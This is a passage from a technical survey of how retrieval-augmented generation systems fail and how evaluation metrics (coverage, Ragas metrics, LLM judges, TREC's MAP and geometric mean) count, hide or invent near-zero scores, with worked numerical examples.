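The result depends on the kind of query. When a language model wrote the queries from encyclopedia articles, HyDE alone beat the cascade on two of the three sets. HyDE's coverage was 32.9 points higher than Hybrid's on machine-written keyword queries, but only 14.2 points higher on real ones. A failure rate measured on artificial questions can therefore be very different from the rate users experience.

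Misses tend to recur on the same questions, so switching methods helps more than repeating the same search. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) describes repeated runs of 25 questions about faults in a large industrial system. With accurately worded questions, the right passage was among the first four results in 41 per cent of runs, but for five questions it never appeared. With inaccurate wording, the rate fell to 19 per cent and seven questions always failed.

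### Documents that do not contain the answer

A retrieval system can return documents that don't answer the question. Coverage in the Danish study counts any returned document, relevant or not. The judge considered most of the documents relevant for only 48.5 per cent of the queries with Semantic and 72.5 per cent with HyDE, about 14 points below each method's coverage.

The passage a system is expected to retrieve may not contain the fact it needs. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), this happened on 27.3 per cent of the steps in multi-step questions. Two methods of searching again raised accuracy by 8.6 and 25.3 per cent on steps where the expected passage had been missing. Accuracy barely changed (−0.5 per cent) on steps where the system had the passage but not the fact.

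The model can also fail when the system has retrieved all the evidence it needs. In *PRISM* (2025), 33 to 53 per cent of the answers that did not match the reference came after complete retrieval, depending on the test. Some of these answers may have been correct but worded differently, since the test required an exact match.

The model's behavior without sufficient evidence determines $q_n$. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them, and replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations (wrong answers). They found that when the text was insufficient, models often answered instead of abstaining. According to VentureBeat, the researchers suggested that having any text may make a model more confident. *CLADE* (2026) examines a likely trigger for such guesses, a passage that narrows the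 answer down without settling it, for instance by naming only the family something belongs to.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with three-part questions when the supplied text covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether a foreign degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether a 70 per cent average is enough, but the text might answer only two of these. When given no instruction on how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 per cent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so on 90 per cent.

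Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to say when the text did not cover something. The rates fell to 0 and 6 per cent. A stricter judge gave higher rates, but the instruction still cut them from 85 and 93 per cent to 2 and 9 per cent. The study is small, with 30 cases by one author.

Telling a model to abstain does not protect it against a text that is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

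### One early error can ruin a chain

Many questions need several steps that depend on one another. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example "What are the specs of the server used in Project X?" The system must find out which server the project uses before it can look up the specifications. If it gets the server wrong, the answer is worthless even if it does the rest perfectly.

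The chance that the whole chain succeeds is a product, as *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) sets out:

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_k$$

Each $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ succeeds if all the earlier steps did. With five steps and a 90 per cent chance at each, the chain succeeds 59 per cent of the time, since $0.9^5 = 0.59$. To reach 90 per cent overall, each step would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

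*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can be used to check this product. Its test has 967 questions of four steps each. One asks which political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, and calculate the number of years (35) before it can find Fine Gael. The models answered from memory and chose from four options.

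| Model, reasoning in writing | Accuracy on steps 1 to 4 | Product of the four | Accuracy on the whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8, 95.7, 92.7, 79.6% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6, 95.9, 93.4, 80.1% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4, 96.3, 91.7, 78.4% | 65.4% | 72.6% |

Gu and colleagues measured accuracy at each step with the correct earlier answers supplied, as the formula requires. The product of these accuracies is five to seven points lower than the actual accuracy, probably because a model that makes a mistake at one step can still pick the right option by luck about one time in four. Without options to choose from, a model that made such a mistake would usually score zero.

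Retrieving a wrong passage can also make later searches more likely to fail. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, studied a retriever that searches for each new passage using the question and everything it has found so far. It found a missing passage 67 per cent of the time when its earlier passages were all correct, but 28 per cent of the time once it had picked up a wrong one.

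Part of this difference is due to difficulty, since a retriever is more likely to make mistakes on hard questions. To separate the effect of the wrong passages from that of difficulty, Qiu and colleagues deleted those passages and ran the same searches again. The success rate rose from 20.8 to 32.1 per cent, so the wrong passages had cut it by about a third. On four-step questions, 70 per cent of the searches at the third step, and 89 per cent at the fourth, already included a wrong passage.

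The error can also come before the first search. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) reports tests with spoken questions that speech recognition software had turned into text, often with garbled names. When the software got more than about one word in five wrong, a simple RAG system did worse on 25.2 per cent of the questions, and a system that searched in several steps did worse on 37.8 per cent. A more capable search method can have a higher average on clean questions and still lose more answers to the same early error.

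A mistake in a chain does not always lead to a wrong answer, because some systems detect it and try again. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, recorded errors such as calling the wrong tool or opening a blocked page. On one test, the model MiroThinker-30B made such errors on 72 per cent of its steps but still answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly. The product formula applies only to errors that later steps cannot repair.

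### Agents that stop searching

Agents, systems in which the language model decides when and what to search, can also fail by searching too little. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave models unsolved biomedical research questions and access to ten databases and other search tools. On a harder set of 525 questions, GLM-5.1 did not search at all on 65 per cent and DeepSeek-V4 on 62 per cent, compared with only 22 per cent for Qwen3.6. When the models did not search, they either declined to answer or relied on memory.

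It is less clear that this lowered their scores. Jeong graded answers against a checklist and counted a question as solved if the answer earned at least half the points. On 657 questions chosen for difficulty, GLM-5.1 solved 26.6 per cent with its tools and 30.8 per cent when Jeong blocked them. An unsolved question has no page with the answer on it, so searching may not have helped much.

GPT-5.5's score fell from 66.7 to 60.8 per cent. Jeong counts this as no measurable difference because the uncertainty intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is real. This drop is about 2.2 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. OpenBioRQ is therefore good evidence that agents sometimes stop searching, but weak evidence that stopping makes their answers worthless.

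Yu and colleagues provide better evidence of harm, using questions that do have findable answers. GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence on 75 of 100 tasks from the XBench-DS test, and answered 41 per cent of the 100 correctly. MiroThinker-30B stopped too early on only one task and answered 73 per cent correctly. The models also differ in other ways, and stopping early did not always lead to a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini completed only 19 tasks without a recorded error, so at least 22 of its 41 correct answers came on tasks with a recorded error.

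### Answers that break off or lose their structure

A system can find the evidence, start its answer well and still lose most of the marks because the output goes wrong later. Kutomanov (2026) measured this in *Instruction Capacity*, using a task other than question answering. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to copy a text of random words while following a list of replacement rules, such as replacing "lake" with "stone". A program compared the copy with the correct text line by line.

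In 995 of 2,958 requests (33.6 per cent), the model skipped, merged or added lines, or its answer ended too soon. Every replacement after that point scored zero. On average, this affected about half of the replacements in those requests, but the share ranged from very few when the error came late to nearly all when it came early.

Long answers broke down much more often. No text of up to 40 words broke down, and each doubling of the length multiplied the odds of a breakdown by about 11. Kutomanov found that the risk grew as the answer went on. If every line had carried the same small risk, doubling the length would only have doubled the odds. The number of rules made no difference when text length and the share of words to replace were the same.

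Kutomanov chose many of the loads to push the model past its limits, so the 33.6 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. It does suggest why long tables and lists can fail as a whole in a way a one-line answer cannot. Part of the loss comes from the marking, because correct words on the wrong lines earned nothing, much as an unreadable table scores zero on WideSearch.

### What softens the split

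A missed document leads to a near-zero score only if the model has no other way to answer, and it often has one. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) mentions that a model can also answer correctly from its own knowledge or from other retrieved documents that happen to contain the same fact. VentureBeat adds that an insufficient text can still help by clarifying an ambiguous question.

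In the mixture formula, these effects raise $q_n$. If the Danish system had answered from memory after an empty search and averaged 3 on those queries instead of 1, Semantic's average would have been 3.81 and HyDE's 4.22. The contribution of coverage to HyDE's lead would have dropped from 0.782 to 0.306, with the same searches and documents. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that giving unanswered queries the lowest score makes coverage the dominant factor.

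The instruction to answer only from retrieved documents, which nearly eliminated unsupported claims in Mohammadi's test, can also stop a model from giving correct answers it would give without them. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model with no documents answered 83.7 per cent of questions about well-known subjects correctly. When it received this instruction and three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Even with normal search results, it was about six points less accurate than with no documents. For example, it could name the team Colin Kaepernick had played for, but replied "Not enough information" when the search did not find the answer.

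Imperfect search results need not cause failure either, if they include the answer. Setiawan gave small models five passages, three with the answer and two that were similar but useless. Exact match among the answered questions was 54.9 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent when the passages were fully supportive. Distracting passages reduce accuracy more in other models. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines*, a Mistral model was 84.8 per cent accurate with only the right document and 73.9 per cent when that document came with the other search results.

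Partial retrieval is most likely to earn partial marks when a question has separate parts. Suppose a question needs three documents and the search finds each with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. If the question asks for three separate prices, the answer earns a third of the marks for each document found. The average score is 0.8, and the answer scores zero only if the search misses all three documents, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. If the documents form a chain, the answer is right only when the search finds all of them. The average score drops to $0.8^3 = 0.51$, and 49 per cent of answers score zero.

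Qiu and colleagues therefore report two figures for a search method: the average share of needed passages it finds, and the share of questions for which it finds them all. The first is more relevant for lists and questions with separate parts, and the second for chains.

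## When is a near-zero score produced by the grading?

The failures described so far were real failures, in which the system missed, lost or misused the evidence. Grading can also produce a near-zero score when the scoring program reads only part of the answer, the metric assigns zero by rule, the judge is harsh or the reference answer is wrong. Some of these scores go to correct answers, and others to systems that declined to answer rather than guess.

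### Matching and parsing

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) reported two errors in their own scoring, one that raised scores and one that lowered them. They tested how models answer when the facts supplied with a question are right, missing or wrong. Their score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as 0.

The first error caused the scoring program to mark right answers wrong. The prompt for the simplest baseline called for names separated by vertical bars, most likely first, and the program kept only the text before the first bar. For questions about a value, such as a dose, Llama 3.1 8B tended to write the subject first and the value second, as in "Piqray | 300 MG". The program then compared the drug's name with the reference dose.

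When Pham Van and Tran scored the whole answer instead, the baseline rose from 14.0 to 27.5. An answer that moves from wrong to right counts twice in this score, so if every corrected answer moved that way, about 7 per cent of all answers had been right but marked wrong. On ClashEval, a test in which most of the supplied documents contain planted errors, the same correction raised the baseline from −70.2 to −40.2.

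The error affected some systems far more than others. On the main test, 78 per cent of Llama's baseline answers contained a bar, compared with 17 per cent for Qwen, the other model. With the error, the Llama baseline would have scored 14.0 points and ranked eighth of the eleven baselines in the main comparison. Without it, the baseline scores 27.5 and ranks first. Pham Van and Tran's own system would have led it by 21 points instead of 7.5.

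The second error counted wrong answers as correct, because an early matching rule accepted any answer that contained the reference name. The same rule had supplied the training labels for the system's selector, a small trained component that picks one of several candidate answers. The selector learned to pick long answers that listed several names, since a list is more likely to include the right one. The rule accepted 435 answers longer than six words from the system, compared with 32 from the simple baseline. Under a strict rule, the system's score fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the baselines' scores changed by only a few points.

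The strict score may also have been wrong, but too low, because a strict comparison rejects even a long sentence that settles on the right name. Pham Van and Tran therefore had a language model extract the final answer from every long reply, without seeing the reference, before the strict comparison. A later version of the system scored 45.3 this way. With Qwen, the score hardly changed when they retrained the selector on the lenient labels (45.3) or gave it the long candidates again (44.9). The results aren't conclusive, because they made these changes one at a time, but they suggest that many of the answers behind the fall to 19.2 were right and were rejected only for their length.

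A prompt can also lead models to give answers that no grader could accept. The prompts in this study asked for the name of an entity, so models replied "Switzerland" to the yes-or-no question "Does absinthe come from Switzerland?"

Crashes need checking too, because they can raise a score as well as lower it. One baseline scored −46.3 on ClashEval in a run where 1,992 of 10,942 items had failed, and −55.9 once the run was complete. If the failed items were counted as abstentions, with a score of 0, they raised the average, because the other items averaged −56.6, close to the complete result.

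### Zeros built into the metrics

Many developers score their systems with Ragas, an open-source toolkit of automatic metrics for RAG. Its answer relevance metric needs no reference answer. A language model reads the answer and writes $N$ questions that it could be answering, three by default. The score is their average similarity to the question the user really asked:

$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(E_{g_i}, E_o)$$

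Here $E_{g_i}$ and $E_o$ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a generated question and of the original question. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and it can fall below 0.

An evasive answer gets a zero regardless of the formula. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the metric, states that the score becomes 0 if the model flags all its generated questions as noncommittal. The toolkit's own user page does not mention this rule.

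A wrong answer, by contrast, can score well on Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, because the metric ignores accuracy. The reply that the first Super Bowl took place on January 15, 1967 scores 0.917. A reply with the wrong year would lead to much the same generated questions and so to a similar score. The share of near-zero scores on this metric therefore mainly reflects how often the model evades the question. The share of perfect scores is also of little use, because even a correct and direct answer seldom scores exactly 1.

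Other metrics in the toolkit have special cases of their own.

| Metric | What it measures | Special case |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the retrieved text supports | Undefined if the answer makes no claims |
| Context precision | How near the top of the search results the useful passages are | 0 if no passage is useful |
| Context entity recall | Share of the entities in the reference answer that also appear in the retrieved text | Undefined if the reference has none, as with "yes" |
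| Tool-call accuracy | Whether an agent made the expected tool calls | 0 if it made none, or by default if the order is wrong |
| Answer accuracy | Agreement with the reference, as the average of two judge ratings | 0 only if both ratings are the lowest |

Ragas' *Faithfulness* divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims, so it is undefined for "I don't know", which contains no claims. The Ragas page does not specify what the software returns in that case, so users have to test it. If a system declines to answer 20 of 100 questions and averages 0.9 on the rest, its average faithfulness is 0.9 when the software skips those 20 and 0.72 when it counts them as zeros.

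The Ragas toolkit's reference page, *Metrics*, documents the zero scores for tool calls. Ragas' answer accuracy metric has no separate mark for an abstention. Its lowest rating is for an answer that is inaccurate or does not address the same question as the reference.

### When people check a judge's zeros

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an R package that includes four of the Ragas metrics, and compares its scores with human ones. Two people and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, scored the same 90 answers, 30 each about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. All the questions were answerable, because the metrics are not designed to score abstentions.

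The comparison used two measures of disagreement between the judge's scores and the human scores. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large gaps more weight. The ratio of the root-mean-square error to the mean absolute error is 1 if all gaps are the same size and about 1.25 if the differences follow a bell curve centered on zero. Rehman and colleagues found a ratio of at least 1.8 for every metric on every document, which suggests that the judge was close to the human scores on most questions and far off on a few.

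For one metric, the published figures are enough to reconstruct those few questions. Context recall measures whether the retrieved text supports the reference answer. Each reference answer about *Alice* consisted of one statement, so the judge could give only 0 or 1. Its average of 0.833 means 25 ones and 5 zeros. The two people disagreed with each other on one question and called the statement supported on all the others. The published errors fit only if both people gave 1 on all five questions where the judge gave 0:

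$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 0.5}{30} = 0.183 \qquad \sqrt{\frac{5 \times 1^2 + 0.5^2}{30}} = 0.418$$

By the judge's marks, the search failed completely on five questions, or 17 per cent of the total. According to the human graders, it did not fail on any of those five. A developer who trusted the judge would have tried to fix a search step that was working.

A high ratio can also be harmless. The highest ratio, about 5.5, was for context recall on the policy brief, where the whole disagreement was a gap of 0.25 on one question.

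A judge and a person can agree on most statements and still find different failures. For faithfulness on the policy brief, the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave the same verdict as the people on 93 per cent of the statements. Nearly all the statements were supported, so two graders could agree that often even if they marked different ones as unsupported. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance, was −0.01 between the judge and the people and 0.62 between the two people. A stronger judge might do better.

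### Declined answers

When a scoring rule gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", the share of near-zero scores combines two outcomes that affect users very differently. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) separated them in *CRAG*, a benchmark of 4,409 questions, by giving 1 to a perfect answer, 0.5 to an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 to a missing one and −1 to an incorrect one. They scored incorrect answers below missing ones because, they argued, invented answers do more to destroy users' trust.

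On this scale, an average of 0.4 can mean 40 per cent perfect answers and 60 per cent missing, or 70 per cent perfect and 30 per cent wrong. The second system helps many more people, but it also gives some people false information, which the first never does. Because the scale starts at −1, only wrong answers count as near-zero here, while a missing answer, which scores 0, is at the midpoint.

Yang and colleagues' "missing" category also includes requests to clarify the question and system errors such as empty responses, so a system that often crashes can look cautious.

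Benchmarks from 2026 keep the separation. Pham Van and Tran count correct, wrong and declined answers separately, and one of their comparisons shows why this is needed. In it, Llama received a false fact for each of 267 questions that it could answer from memory. CAD and AdaCAD are methods that push a model towards the supplied text.

| Method | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 19.9% | 12.0% | 68.2% |
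| CAD | 47.9% | 11.2% | 40.8% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 16.5% | 32.2% | 51.3% |

Under right-or-wrong marking, between 87 and 89 per cent of the answers from each of the first three methods would score 0. AdaCAD would rank slightly ahead, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the simple baseline.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested a telecommunications company's RAG system, with two people marking each answer from 1 to 5. An abstention got a 3 if the reference contained the answer, a factually wrong answer got a 2, and an off-topic one got a 1. The threshold for a near-zero score has to be set to fit the rubric. Here, a 2 becomes 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.1 would miss every answer that was wrong but on topic.

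The test also includes 15 questions whose answers are not in the company's documents. The right reply to these is "I don't know", which the answer relevance metric in Ragas would score as zero.

Each scale also sets how sure a system must be before a guess improves its score. If a right answer earns $r$, a wrong one $w$ and an abstention $d$, then a guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $qr + (1-q)w$ on average. That is more than $d$ when

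$$q > \frac{d-w}{r-w}$$

| Scale | Right | Declined | Wrong | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong marking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Brabant | 5 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |

A developer who tunes a system to right-or-wrong marking will therefore end up with one that never declines.

### Strict and lenient judges

As Chong pointed out, if one judge is stricter than another by a constant amount, the difference cancels out in a comparison of systems' averages, but not in a comparison of their shares of answers at or below a threshold. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers from each of two systems from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 1. The lenient judge gives system A 5 ones, 20 twos and 75 tens, and gives system B 5 ones and 95 sevens. The strict judge gives every answer one point less. System A's average is 1.25 points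 higher than system B's under both judges, but its share of answers at or below the threshold is 5% under the lenient judge and 25% under the strict one, while system B's is 5% under both.

| | Average | Near-zero share | Perfect-score rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient judge | 7.95 | 5% | 75% |
| A, strict judge | 6.95 | 25% | 0% |
| B, lenient judge | 6.70 | 5% | 0% |
| B, strict judge | 5.70 | 5% | 0% |

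A leads by 1.25 points under both judges. The two systems fail equally often under the lenient judge, but A fails five times as often as B under the strict one. So even a comparison of near-zero shares can depend on the judge. A smaller shift can also matter, and in Chong's study some judges scored almost a full point lower than the first judge on a scale of five.

In practice, a stricter or more generous judge seldom shifts every score by the same amount. A mark at the bottom of the scale cannot go lower, so a strict judge lowers the average of a system with many zeros less than it lowers the averages of others. Strictness also varies with what the judge is marking. In the study by Rehman and colleagues, the judge gave lower scores than people did for answer relevance and higher scores for context precision, on all three documents.

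Researchers often validate a judge by correlating its marks with human marks, as Brabant does for a range of automatic metrics. But adding a constant to every mark does not change the correlation, so a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still produce a very different share of near-zero scores. A direct check is to apply the near-zero threshold to both sets of marks and count the answers that fall below it in only one set.

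The share is most stable when few scores lie near the threshold. ListQA, for example, has a gap just above zero, and its four judges gave almost the same share of zeros. With marks from 0 to 10, an analyst can get a similar effect by placing the threshold in any gap between the low marks and the rest, and by also reporting the share at a neighbouring threshold.

### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, a right answer usually scores zero. Let $e$ be the fraction of questions with a wrong reference and $p$ the true share of failed answers. If no answer matches a wrong reference by accident, the near-zero share that the grader reports is

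$$p_{\text{reported}} = e + (1-e)\,p$$

If a share $e$ of the reference answers is wrong, a perfect system would still score near zero on a share $e$ of the questions. These false failures make up more of the near-zero scores as systems improve. With 3 per cent of references wrong, a system that fails on 30 per cent of questions has a reported near-zero share of 32.1 per cent, and only about one in fifteen of those scores is false. For a system that fails on 2 per cent, the reported share is 4.9 per cent, and about 60 per cent of those scores are false.

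A reference answer can also go out of date. In CRAG, 23 per cent of the questions concern facts that change quickly or in real time, such as stock prices. Yang and colleagues saved web pages and other data when they wrote these questions, and the reference answers match that snapshot. A system that searched today's web instead could give the correct current price and receive −1.

### Sorting the near-zero answers

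An evaluator can find out what a near-zero share contains by reading every near-zero answer, or a random sample if there are too many. The evaluator needs the question, the raw output, the text that the scoring program compared, the reference answer and the source documents. Hiding the system's name helps keep the sorting fair. The evaluator puts each answer into the first category in this table that fits.

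| Category | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The raw output contains no answer, only a blank or an error message | Run the question again, and report a crash that recurs as a system failure |
| Misparsed | The scoring program compared something other than the answer the system gave | Repair the program and score all systems again |
| Declined | The system declined to answer | Report it separately, and count it as right if the question has no answer |
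| Misgraded | The answer is right, but the matching rule, the judge or the reference is wrong | Correct the rule, mark or reference for all systems |
| Wrong | None of the above applies | Count it as a wrong answer |

In some cases, the analyst has to decide what the system is for before classifying a near-zero score. If the question asked for a table and the system replied in prose, the reply is a real failure when other software has to read it, even if every fact in it is right, but the analyst should treat it as misparsed when a person will read it.

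The sample then gives an estimate for the whole test. Suppose 120 of 1,000 answers score near zero, and a random sample of 40 of them contains 22 wrong, 8 declined, 3 empty, 4 misparsed and 3 misgraded answers. The estimated share of wrong answers is 12 per cent times 22/40, or 6.6 per cent, and the estimated share of declined answers is 2.4 per cent. These estimates can have a large sampling error.

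Reading the near-zero answers reveals only answers that were wrongly failed. In Pham Van and Tran's study, the lenient rule gave full marks to long lists, so the analyst should also read a sample of the answers with full marks. Pham Van and Tran also recommend comparing answer lengths across systems, which would have revealed the 435 long answers before anyone read them.

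## Which figures should be reported beside the average?

Researchers who evaluate search engines encountered this problem more than twenty years ago. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly series of tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises for search systems. From 2003 to 2005 it included a Robust track, which focused on the queries that systems handled worst. Voorhees (2003) gave the reason: "Users remember abject failures." A few such failures can make people mistrust a search engine and stop using it, yet barely lower its average score over many queries.

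The cause is TREC's usual measure, mean average precision (MAP). For each query, a system returns a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents. For each relevant document in the list, the evaluator calculates what fraction of the documents up to and including that one are relevant. Average precision (AP) is the mean of these fractions over all the relevant documents, counting 0 for each one the system missed. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, its AP is (1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. MAP is the mean of the AP scores over all queries.

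Hard queries already have low scores, so a system that fails on them completely lowers its average only a little. In a test of 50 queries, a fall from 0.10 to 0 on one query lowers MAP by 0.002, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 on an easy query cancels it. Voorhees writes in *Overview of TREC 2004* that the first year of the track gave strong evidence that tuning a system for its average mainly improves results on queries it already handles well, sometimes at the expense of the worst ones. For example, two teams whose abstracts appear in NIST's *Proceedings* (2003), from the University of Glasgow and the Fondazione Ugo Bordoni, added related words to the queries, and both got better results overall but worse results on the worst queries.

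### How TREC measured failure

The track's simplest measure was the share of queries with no relevant document among the first ten results:

$$\text{share of misses} = \frac{\text{queries with no relevant document in the top ten}}{\text{all queries}}$$

The number of misses is the search-engine counterpart of the near-zero share, and it can rank systems quite differently from mean average precision (MAP). Tomlinson (2005), in *Robust, Web and Terabyte Retrieval with Hummingbird SearchServer at TREC 2004*, reported ten runs of a commercial search engine (a run is the complete output of one configuration). The run with the highest MAP, 0.320, also had the most misses, 8 out of 49 new queries. Another run had a MAP of 0.299 and missed only 3.

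A second measure looked at how good the worst results were. If $AP_{(1)}$ is a system's lowest score, $AP_{(2)}$ its next lowest and so on, the mean over its $X$ worst queries is

$$\text{MAP}(X) = \frac{1}{X}\sum_{i=1}^{X} AP_{(i)}$$

NIST plotted this for every $X$ from 1 up to a quarter of the queries and reported the area under the curve. The very worst queries count most because every point on the curve includes them.

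The two measures can disagree. NIST's result sheet for one run from 2004 gives separate figures for 200 old queries and 49 new ones.

| Measure | Old queries | New queries |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.261 | 0.286 |
| Share of misses | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Area for the worst quarter | 0.011 | 0.022 |

The run missed a larger share of the new queries, although its average on them was higher. By the area measure, its worst results were better on the new queries. Neither difference means much, since the run missed only 7 of the 49 new queries (14.3 per cent), and 5 misses instead of 7 would have brought the two shares close together.

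Small numbers like these were a problem throughout the track. In *Measuring ineffectiveness* (2004), Voorhees reported that both measures were less stable than the traditional ones. With 100 queries, as in 2003, each miss changes the share of misses by 1 percentage point, and the area depends on 25 queries with tiny scores. NIST's *TREC 2004 Robust Track Guidelines* (2004) therefore raised the number of queries to 250, of which 249 proved usable, but did not settle which measure should count most.

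In the same year, the organisers of TREC's question-answering test grouped the questions into 65 series, each about one subject such as the comet Hale-Bopp, so that systems would have to keep track of context. The series also turned out to be a better unit of comparison. Scores on single questions were highly skewed, and Voorhees found that combining the scores within each series avoided this. But combining scores also hides failures, since a series with four right answers and two worthless ones gets one moderately good score.

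### The geometric mean

For the Robust track, Voorhees wanted a measure that used every query and still gave weight to the bad ones. The geometric mean does this by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. Beitzel, Jensen and Frieder (2009), in *GMAP*, an encyclopedia entry on the measure, point out that it can also be calculated as a mean of logarithms:

$$\text{GMAP} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max(AP_i, \varepsilon)\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \max(AP_i, \varepsilon)\right)$$

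A single score of zero would make the product zero, so a small constant $\varepsilon$, usually 0.00001 in TREC-style tests, replaces each zero score. Doubling any score above the constant raises the geometric mean by the same proportion, whether the score goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. In the example of 50 queries, the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 increases the geometric mean by 0.4 per cent, while the fall from 0.10 to 0 lowers it by 17 per cent.

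*Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track* (Voorhees, 2005) reports that the geometric mean showed promise because it emphasised queries with poor results and was more stable than the two earlier measures on the same number of queries. Because the 2005 test used only 50 queries, all known to be difficult, NIST's *TREC 2005 Robust Track Guidelines* (2005) made the geometric mean the official measure and dropped the other two.

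The change could affect the order of systems. In 2005, according to NIST's *Robust track results*, a run from the University of Massachusetts had a MAP of 0.200 and a geometric mean of 0.102. A run from the company Sabir Research had a lower MAP, 0.184, but a higher geometric mean, 0.114, on the same queries. One query could account for the whole difference in geometric mean, so the higher figure doesn't show that Sabir's system failed on fewer queries. Raising one of the 50 AP scores from about 0.0003 to 0.1 would increase the geometric mean by the same 12 or 13 per cent.

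Tomlinson (2006), in *Comparing the Robustness of Expansion Techniques and Retrieval Measures*, tested the geometric mean with blind feedback, a technique in which the search engine treats its own first few results as relevant and adds words from them to the query. If those results are off topic, the added words will be too, so the technique seldom helps the worst queries and often harms them. A good measure of robustness should therefore not rise when blind feedback is used, but the geometric mean rose in all 22 experiments, which covered several European languages.

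Tomlinson's tables also give the number of queries with a relevant document in the top ten. Blind feedback lowered that number in 8 of the experiments, raised it in 4 and left it unchanged in 10. In one experiment with 48 Hungarian queries, the number fell from 43 to 42 while the geometric mean rose from 0.128 to 0.188. Almost half of that rise came from one query. Its first relevant document had been missing or very far down the list, and moved up to about twelfth place, where someone who read only the first ten results would not see it.

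Tomlinson concluded that the geometric mean is unsuitable for measuring robustness, and preferred measures based on the rank of the first relevant document. That conclusion may be too strong, because the net loss over all 22 experiments was only 10 queries out of 1,400, and many weak results improved. Ravana and Moffat (2008), in *Exploring Evaluation Metrics*, also found that the geometric mean handles differences in difficulty between queries more consistently than MAP does. But the 22 experiments do show that the geometric mean can rise while the number of complete failures also rises, so it can't replace a count of those failures.

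### Twenty answers, measured in every way

To compare the possible figures, suppose that system Z is asked 20 questions. In ascending order, its scores are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, followed by twelve scores of 1. Z declined to answer one of the two questions with a score of 0, and the other zero and the 0.05 are wrong answers. The scores add up to 16, so the average is 0.80. This is the same average as for system X, which scores 0.8 on every question, and system Y, which scores 1 on 80 per cent of questions and 0 on the rest.

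With a threshold of 0.1, Z's near-zero share is 3/20, or 15 per cent, and its perfect-score rate is 12/20, or 60 per cent. Its average over answered questions, which leaves out the three near-zero answers, is 15.95/17, or 0.94.

A percentile is the score that a given percentage of answers do not exceed. With 20 answers, the 10th percentile is the second-lowest score, here 0, and the 25th percentile is the fifth-lowest, here 0.7. The median is the 50th percentile, which is 1 for Z.

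The mean of the worst 5 or 10 per cent of question scores is calculated like MAP(X), with question scores in place of AP. In finance, this figure is called conditional value at risk. The worst 5 per cent of Z's answers is one answer and the worst 10 per cent is two. Both answers score 0, so both means are 0. The mean of the worst 25 per cent is (0 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.6 + 0.7)/5, or 0.27.

| Figure | System X | System Z | System Y |
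|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Near-zero share (threshold 0.1) | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Perfect-score rate | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Average over answered questions | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25th percentile | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10th percentile | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 25% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
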